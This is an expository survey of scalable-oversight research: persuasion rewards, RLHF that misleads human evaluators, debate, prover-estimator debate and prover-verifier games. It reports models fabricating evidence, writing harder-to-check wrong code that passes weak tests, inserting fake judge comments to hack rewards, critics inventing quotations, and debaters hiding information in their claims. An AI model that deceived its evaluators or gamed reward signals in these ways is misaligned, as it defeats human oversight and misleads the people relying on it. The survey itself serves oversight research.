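Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways to follow instructions. A phrase that exploits one model may therefore exploit others. Suppose two consumers each score 60 percent alone, and both adopt any answer that follows the phrase "official answer key". If the producer always uses this phrase and gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, both consumers rise to 80 percent. The transfer ratio is 1, although the messages contain no reasons and both consumers now accept every wrong answer the producer gives.

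A message that only states the answer could also transfer almost perfectly, because any model can copy "The answer is 50". *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* warns that on short tasks without tools, the best strategy for the model writing the messages may be to solve the problem itself and tell the reader to copy the solution.

Asawa and colleagues treat transfer to other companies' models as evidence that the advice is interpretable, but the nonsense prompts show that transfer alone cannot establish this. The advice itself is better evidence. Before training, one of their producers answered a request to fix a software bug with a long list of general steps. After training, it gave a single command that a programmer could read and check, to find every mention of the faulty property in the code.

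None of these studies measures how much of the transferred gain comes from weaknesses that the models share. Testing on consumers from different families makes a shared quirk less likely but doesn't rule it out. People are a more independent check, since a phrase that sways every model may have no effect on them. In the image game, a comparison with human readers showed that the trained producers' captions suited the fixed consumer better than people. Testing with a second model that had the same quirks as the first might not have revealed that difference.

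## Do the messages inform or only persuade?

A message can persuade many readers, both models and people, without helping any of them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can test for this by comparing how often readers accept right answers and wrong answers when a message supports them. The *acceptance gap* is the first rate minus the second.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall acceptance | Acceptance gap |
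|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| After training | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 15 points |

The messages have become more persuasive but less informative. With two possible answers per question, the consumer's accuracy falls from 70 to 57.5 percent under the earlier accuracy formula.

A reward for right answers doesn't always prevent this. If the producer backs the right answer 90 percent of the time, the same change in acceptance raises accuracy from 70 to 83.5 percent. The later messages would then get a higher reward, even though the consumer has become much worse at catching the producer's mistakes.

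### When human approval is the target

An early test with human readers examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a reward model to predict people's judgements, then trains a language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied RLHF to two models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

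One model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. The other model wrote Python programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to read and test. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers imitated them by basing the training reward on only the two easiest tests.

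| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate. If we treat their accuracy as unchanged, the first two columns show whether the extra approvals went to right or wrong outputs, because approving a wrong output raises the error rate and approving a right one lowers it. For programs, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first row, errors rose much more than approval, so evaluators must also have approved fewer right answers. The acceptance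 gap shrank in all three cases.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests. In the question task, both models made up evidence, but the trained model's made-up evidence fitted its argument better.

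Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the same questions. The models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less than before. In the question task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on how well the model argued for it. People found its explanations unconvincing and tended to say they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the program's correctness more closely. The two tasks probably differed because a program is both the answer and the text people read, so rewarding correct programs also changed what the evaluators saw.

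This comparison suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the misleading behaviour. It does not test a downstream reward, because the reward for correctness did not depend on any reader's answer.

### Training on belief alone

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained producers with no reward for correctness. They used 1,221 cases tried at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. The producer acted as prosecutor and argued for conviction over three rounds. The consumer, a fixed Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, saw the arguments but not the evidence list, and estimated the probability of guilt after each round.

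The reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f

where μ₀ is the consumer's belief in the defendant's guilt at the start, μ₃ is its belief after the third round, and f is a score for correct formatting. A neutral consumer started at 0.5. A stubborn one started at 0.1, with instructions to demand overwhelming evidence.

With the stubborn consumer, 100 steps of GRPO increased the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a producer with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The largest possible shift was 0.9. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. Although it was instructed to be honest, the trained 4-billion-parameter producer cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub in a case about a stolen bag of clothes. Neither was in the evidence, and the video would have been impossible at the time.

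Fabrication worked partly because the consumer's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". The consumer had no way to check this, so believing the claims was reasonable.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which tactics were associated with higher belief in guilt, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the consumer what to believe had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with higher belief, so the producer could gain from honest tactics too, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

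Some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deliberate deception. When Wei and colleagues asked the producers whether invented claims were true, versions from later in training accepted the same claims more often than earlier versions did. They made more of these mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial.

### Penalising the tactics

The most successful remedy had three parts. The prompt described 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones, such as fabrication and threats. Before reinforcement learning, the producer also trained on 614 clean examples from GPT-5.4 mini. During reinforcement learning, the reward became

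r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f − 0.3·n

where n is the number of different forbidden tactics that another model found in the producer's arguments. Leaving aside the formatting score, a producer that shifted belief by 0.86 using three forbidden tactics would now earn −0.04.

| Training with the penalty | Producer | Fall in forbidden tactics | Rise in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and penalty | 4 billion parameters | 56.7% | 27.3% |
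| Prompt and penalty | 8 billion | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Prompt, clean examples and penalty | 4 billion | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Prompt, clean examples and penalty | 8 billion | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The original reward had raised the belief shift by 76 percent for the smaller producer and 132 percent for the larger one, so the penalty removed much of the gain in persuasion. It also reduced coercive tactics more than factual distortions, though the distortions matter most to a consumer trying to find the right answer.

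Without the penalty, the prompt and clean examples reduced forbidden tactics at first, but the producers soon returned to them under the original reward. The producers sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in their reasoning and then used it. Training a producer to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at recognising them but barely changed how many forbidden tactics it used.

The same Qwen3.5 model acted as consumer, applied the penalty and counted violations in the final tests, so a producer could have learned to avoid detection by that model. Human annotators checked its verdicts on 30 games, including some from producers trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95 percent of them. The agreement is reassuring, but 30 games is a small sample.

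### What carries over to a reward for right answers

Wei and colleagues rewarded producers for shifting beliefs, so convicting an innocent defendant was rewarded as much as convicting a guilty one. The rise to six fabrications per game therefore doesn't predict how often a producer rewarded only for right answers would fabricate. Another difference is that most consumers aren't told to treat every claim as true.

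The result is more relevant to producers that are given the label during training or are nearly always right, since for them a correctness reward works much like a persuasion reward. In the shirt example, an invented receipt showing a price of 50 dollars could earn as much reward as the arithmetic. The finding that the effects of instructions and clean examples don't last also applies in part, since any reward that favours a forbidden tactic can undo them.

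### Plausible explanations and fixed judges

The producer can sway a fixed consumer without being trained to persuade. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

Some explanations were plain justifications, some were step-by-step reasoning, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The two controls were a vacuous explanation, which referred to "key visual elements" without naming any, and a mismatched one, which gave the reasoning for a different question. The table is based on rejection rates averaged across the 14 judges.

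| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 points |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | 16.9 points |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17.3 points |
| Vacuous | 74.9% | 54.5% | 20.4 points |
| Mismatched | 46.0% | 25.5% | 20.5 points |

Plausible explanations made the judges accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, and the gap between the two hardly changed. The vacuous text slightly reduced acceptance, so an explanation had to support the particular answer to be persuasive, but it didn't have to be right. With a plausible explanation, a judge accepted 36 to 39 percent of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

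The gap has a weakness as a measure. A consumer that accepts nearly everything must have a small gap, however well it can rank the answers. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to discriminate from its general willingness to accept. Let R_w be the rejection rate for wrong answers and R_r the rate for right ones, and let z convert each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

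d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_r)

c = ½ [z(R_w) + z(R_r)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater willingness to accept. For the average rates in the table, d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46 without explanations, and d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84 with plain justifications. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge and found that, on average, judges became clearly more willing to accept answers, but their discrimination didn't clearly change. This shows that the explanations added little information the judges could use, but the small fall in the gap doesn't show that the judges became worse at telling answers apart.

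On average, arguments full of rhetoric swayed the judges no more than plain justifications did. The effect of explanations varied by judge. They barely changed how willing Gemini 3.1 Pro was to accept answers, but they helped GPT-5.6 Luna tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from being persuaded of a wrong one. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93 percent correctly on their own. They rejected 84 percent of deliberately wrong answers, but only 77 percent when those answers came with persuasive explanations. Telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers on the main questions by 25 percent, and telling them to answer the question first raised it by 13 percent. The effect varied, with the conservative instruction adding 22.7 points for one judge and subtracting 1 point for another.

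Text-only consumers have the same problem. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on exam questions in many subjects. After three rounds of messages supporting the right answer, it corrected 85 percent of its mistakes. After three rounds of misleading messages, it abandoned 51 percent of its right answers. Its acceptance gap was 34 points, so it did distinguish good corrections from bad ones, though not reliably.

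In Cheng and You's Bayesian-persuasion experiments, the results depended heavily on the consumer model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter producer to change a fixed Llama model's opinion on a seven-point scale. In three-round conversations, GRPO raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also raised the shift for two consumers not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.58 for a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.87 for a Qwen model.

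The untrained producer moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained producer moved Llama, so a high reward can come from a consumer that is easy to persuade as much as from a good argument. Cheng and You take the gains with new consumers as evidence that the producer did not merely exploit the consumer it was trained with, but the consumers might share a weakness. Because the claims were matters of opinion without labels, the acceptance gap cannot show whether the gains came from good arguments or from such a weakness.

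### Penalising the acceptance of wrong answers

A different reward can widen the gap. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained producers to sound confident only when they were likely to be right. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A fixed listener, also a Mistral model, estimated how likely it was to accept each one. The listener was told to ignore its own knowledge, and a program removed the answer itself from the text, so that the listener would judge how confident the rest sounded.

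An answer counted as accepted if this probability exceeded the median of 0.66. The training then ranked the possible outcomes:

(right, accepted) = (wrong, rejected) > (right, rejected) > (wrong, accepted)

Training with direct preference optimisation made the higher-ranked answer in each pair more likely relative to the lower-ranked one. Unlike a reward for acceptance, this ranking gives full credit for a wrong answer that the listener rejects, so it encourages the producer to express doubt.

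Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed people answers from the original and trained models and removed questions people already knew the answers to. The acceptance rates are calculated from their counts.

| Producer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 8 points |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 40 points |

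People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Only five annotators took part, but the fall in wrong acceptances was statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come from the trained model declining to answer more often. In a larger automated test, it gave no answer to 25 percent of the questions, compared with 0.8 percent before training.

Rewarding correctness alone helped much less than training with the listener. The automated test measured how often a right answer got a higher acceptance probability than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The original model scored 0.54, a model trained only to prefer right answers scored 0.58, and the model trained with the listener scored 0.74.

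The messages became more informative without necessarily containing better reasons. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model answered "December" with 100 percent confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The rationale doesn't explain why the answer is right, but the confidence is still useful because training had linked it to the model's chance of being correct. The same confident tone from another source might not be informative.

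### Rewarding reasoning that a listener can follow

Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, used a listener to improve a producer's reasoning. Their producer predicted which of two images people would prefer and explained its choice. A fixed copy of the model it started from read the explanation without the final answer, and gave the image that people had actually preferred a probability of p. The reward was

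r = r_fmt + 0.5·r_acc + 0.5·max(0, p − 0.5)

Here r_fmt is 1 for correct formatting and r_acc is 1 if the producer chose the right image. A well-formatted response with the right choice and p = 0.9 gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. An explanation that convinces the listener of the wrong image gets nothing from the last term but no penalty either, whereas Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked this as the worst outcome.

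Accuracy rose only from 67.2 to 67.4 percent on the ImageReward test, whose images came from older generators. It rose more on images from newer generators. The table shows accuracy on 5,139 pairs where people's preferences were clear, and each figure has a margin of error of 1.2 points. In the last column, a fixed sentence replaced the reasoning.

| Reward | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
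| No listener | 72% | 73% |
| Listener | 76% | 70% |

The producer trained without the listener did just as well when its reasoning was removed, so its explanations had little to do with its answers. For the producer trained with the listener, removing the reasoning lowered its score by 6 points. Its reasoning also contradicted its answers slightly less often, 8.3 percent of the time compared with 10.1 percent, as judged by another model. Training with the listener therefore seems to have made the explanations matter more to the producer's choices. The study did not test whether people could use the explanations to spot a wrong choice.

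### Soundness or plausibility?

On its own, a fixed listener's agreement measures how plausible a message seems. Cai and colleagues' judges agreed more often whether or not the answer was right, and Wei and colleagues' consumer accepted evidence that did not exist. The same doubt applies to consultancy, where the speaker is unopposed, and to provers rewarded only for a verifier's score. Comparing agreement with labels can show whether the listener agrees more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

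Even a wide acceptance gap does not prove that the reasons are sound. In the shirt example, a producer could support the right answer with a bad argument: "Shops like round prices, and 50 is the next one above 40." If the listener accepts this as readily as the fact that 40 dollars is 80 percent of the original price, the two messages contribute equally to the gap. To test for soundness, researchers would have to keep the answer the same, introduce an error into the reasoning and check whether the listener agrees less often.

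A model's agreement is also a poor substitute for a person's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it had changed real people's minds. All the models matched the human results only slightly. They gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A producer trained against such a listener could learn to sound credible and stay on topic without giving better reasons.

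## Does an opposing speaker keep messages informative?

In *debate*, two producers defend different answers to the same question, and a judge reads both sides and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions that people can't easily judge. Both debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making statements. Each is rewarded only for winning, and neither reward includes the label. In a common version, if the judge's final confidence in one answer is q, the debater defending it earns q and the opponent earns 1 − q.

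The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater with a wrong answer will usually lose, and models that choose their own answers will learn to choose true ones. After training, the model can answer the question without a debate.

Suppose the debaters disagree about what a shirt cost just before a sale in May. They can read the shop's records, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. The records contain the sentence "The shirt cost 48 dollars until March, when we raised the price to 50." The debater defending 48 quotes "The shirt cost 48 dollars". The quotation is accurate, and a judge who read nothing else might be 80 percent confident in 48. The opponent then quotes the rest of the sentence, and the judge's confidence in 48 drops to 5 percent. The debater earns 0.05 for the selective quotation, whereas a consultant with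 no opponent would have earned 0.8.

For this to work, the opponent must be able to find the missing words, and the judge must understand why they matter. The debaters need roughly equal ability, and training has to bring them close to equilibrium. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so when a model debates a copy of itself, its average reward is 0.5 however accurate the judge is. A confident tone that suits either answer gives no advantage once both sides use it. But it earns reward until the opponent starts using it too, so debate doesn't remove the incentive to use rhetoric.

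### Early tests, 2022 to 2024

Many early tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates with human judges who had limited access to the story. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. These debates were longer, and the judge could ask questions. Debates between people led to more accurate judgements than consultancy did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

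*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) also hid the story from the judge but used stronger language models as debaters. Debate beat consultancy, and choosing more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90 percent of the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline to beat. The advantage of debate also shrank when the judge could see the story, so part of the benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passages.

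In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on reading questions about a text hidden from the judge, and on mathematics, programming and logic questions, where the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. They found similar gains on the reading questions, but smaller and less consistent gains on the others.

These studies did not change the debaters' weights. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described training debaters through self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself, and also training the judge. According to Arnesen and colleagues, that work did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

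### Training debaters to win

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. They used hard questions from QuALITY, and the judge couldn't see the stories the questions were about. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge read all four speeches and gave its confidence in each answer.

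The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, initially agreed with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on human judgements of earlier debates and consultancies. After that, they did not train it further, even on the new debaters' speeches.

The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They first learned from transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4, then from debates with themselves. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average final confidence in the answer it defended. Training then aimed to make the model prefer one speech over the other with probability

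P = σ( 7·(r₁ − r₂) )

where σ converts any number into a probability. For example, if the speeches earned 0.8 and 0.6, the target probability for the better one would be about 80 percent. The consultants trained in a similar way, but without an opponent.

The fully trained debater won 67 percent of its debates against other versions of itself, while the version that had learned only from transcripts won 31 percent. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters, a highly significant difference over 433 test questions.

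Training also made the consultants more persuasive. The judge sided with them 50 percent of the time, up from 36, but became no more accurate. Since consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, the judge's acceptance rate must have risen by about 14 points for each, leaving the acceptance gap unchanged.

Two further baselines help to explain why debate did better. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training.

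| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A consultant defending one answer (single consultancy) | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged (ensembled consultancy) | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate came from giving the judge a case for each answer, even though neither consultant had read the other's speech. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates. In one transcript, the debaters disagreed about whether a family was travelling as missionaries or to make money. Each accused the other of misinterpreting a quotation, which gave the judge little new information. The results therefore give little support to the idea that debate works through refutation.

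The opponent seems to have mattered more during training. Fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Consultants quoted fewer, though the decline was barely significant, and by the end 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from their first. An assertion without evidence may persuade a judge who reads only one side, but it looks weak next to an opponent's evidence.

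The debaters' skills also transferred to a new judge better than the consultants' did. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the different versions of the debaters, their win rates correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

### Debate in mathematics

When a story is hidden from the judge, the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debaters that were instead more capable than the judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge assessed each solution eight times, and the model's reward was the share of verdicts in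 the solution's favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution, argued against it and was rewarded with the share of verdicts against it. A third version rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Labels | 77.3% |

At peak accuracy, adding the critic closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the labels. The difference grew later in training, because accuracy fell in the baseline but held up in debate. This matters for questions without labels, because the developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

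In the baseline, the solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, this impersonation did not develop, and the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer.

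The critic's messages were less reliable. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected them, so it learned to quibble over ambiguous wording. In early runs it also wrote longer and longer criticisms, which persuaded the judge on almost every problem. Limiting its messages to 50 to 150 words prevented this.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, and the judge often failed to catch them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the stronger judge. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, solutions also became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Debate can therefore improve the solver's answers even when the critic's messages are misleading.

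### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used debaters without training them and let the judge see everything they saw. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

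| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the other three pairings, debate reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and barely changed its rejection of right ones. The critic therefore widened the acceptance gap, rather than just making the judge more sceptical of every solution.

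Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had a criticism to read. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

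A single criticism provided almost all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) also found that an untrained critic can help. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then simulated training by selecting more and more strictly for high reward. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting the solutions that the judge preferred without a critic eventually lowered accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted this, but also selecting the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference. A reply from the solver helped on programming problems but hurt on proofs.

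Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver, because a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone in their preliminary experiments. A long training run may give the solver time to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas Arcadia's simulation could only select from solutions the model had already written. The simulation's main tests also used only 28 problems, and Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that stronger selection might have shown a benefit from a better critic.

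### What happens with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life. The debaters had no hidden text. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

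| Judge | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, but consultancy did not. However, people in the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so more than half of their gain could have come merely from abandoning mistaken beliefs. With an average of about 100 people per experiment, the 9-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be due to chance. Among model judges, the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 was barely significant, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant. Most other model judges did not gain as people did.

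Rhetoric can also sway people when both sides are present. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, contain more jargon or fallacies, or repeat an early impression. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (with a margin of error of nearly 6 points). The researchers rewrote the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the shift did not depend on being right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one language model, so the effect may be larger than it would be for typical rhetoric.

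Messages can also carry hidden information when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that, in one form of debate, a debater can slightly bias its claims to reveal something unrelated to the question and still have a good chance of winning. The amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An opponent rewarded only for winning has no reason to expose this unless doing so would change the verdict.

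### Lies that are too hard to refute

Sometimes an opponent knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments with people.

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to find out that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of these claims is false. But to show which one, the opponent would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If the opponent guesses a range, the debater can divide it into ten smaller ranges and make the same claim about each. With one false range at each step, the opponent has a one-in-a-million chance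 of guessing correctly six times in a row.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if a dishonest one uses vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. This gives up one of debate's main attractions, that the judge and debaters can concentrate on one disputed point.

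Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that attraction but no longer require the opponent to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and labels its probability too high or too low, and earns a reward only if the label is correct.

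Suppose one of ten claims is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it gains nothing by hiding the mistake. In the full protocol, the prover divides the chosen claim again, and the judge checks a claim directly only in the last round.

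The guarantee that an honest prover can win has two main conditions. The prover must know the answers to all its smaller claims, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about those claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

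Suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case. For a proof that fails if any of its ten steps is wrong, ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, the guarantee is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the proof, so the proof would provide a much weaker training signal.

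The protocol may reject a true answer if the prover has only unstable arguments for it. An honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average, using computation comparable to the prover's if each step has only a few claims. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per step, which is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten. The theory also assumes that training gets close to equilibrium. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

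In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the protocol on QuALITY questions with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The provers barely changed, their smaller claims often had little to do with the original one, and the estimators' probabilities did not reliably improve. This shows that the protocol is hard to train with small models. The study did not measure whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

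### Compared with a reward for right answers

When labels are available, training a model directly on them is simpler and, in the maths experiment, gave higher accuracy than debate. Debate is mainly useful when there are no labels. In training with labels, however, a producer that always backs the right answer gets no reward for helping the consumer reject wrong ones. Debate with assigned answers could also address this weakness, because the producer defending the right answer gains by exposing the flaws in the wrong one.

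Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for leading the fixed judge to the true verdict, a downstream reward based on labels. The critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to give accurate verdicts itself, so the difficulty was in changing the judge's verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge responded too little to the critic's messages or that its verdicts were too noisy.

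Debate takes longer to train than a single producer. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver took longer to reach its peak. Using separate models for the solver and critic would have doubled the memory needed for their weights. The word limit that stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

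Most of these drawbacks apply only during training, since the trained model can answer without a debate. But its users then don't see the opposing speaker's criticism, which might have helped them notice a mistake.

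## What changes when the reading model is trained to reject false messages?

A fixed consumer doesn't learn, so if it accepts one invented receipt for the shirt, it will accept the next one too, and the producer can keep using the trick. A *prover-verifier game* also trains the consumer (the verifier), partly on false messages that the producer (the prover) wrote to fool it.

The idea comes from interactive proofs in the theory of computation, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks for both. The verifier is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes", whatever the truth is. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

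### Completeness and soundness

A reliable verifier needs two properties:

- *Completeness*: if the right answer is yes, some prover can always convince the verifier.
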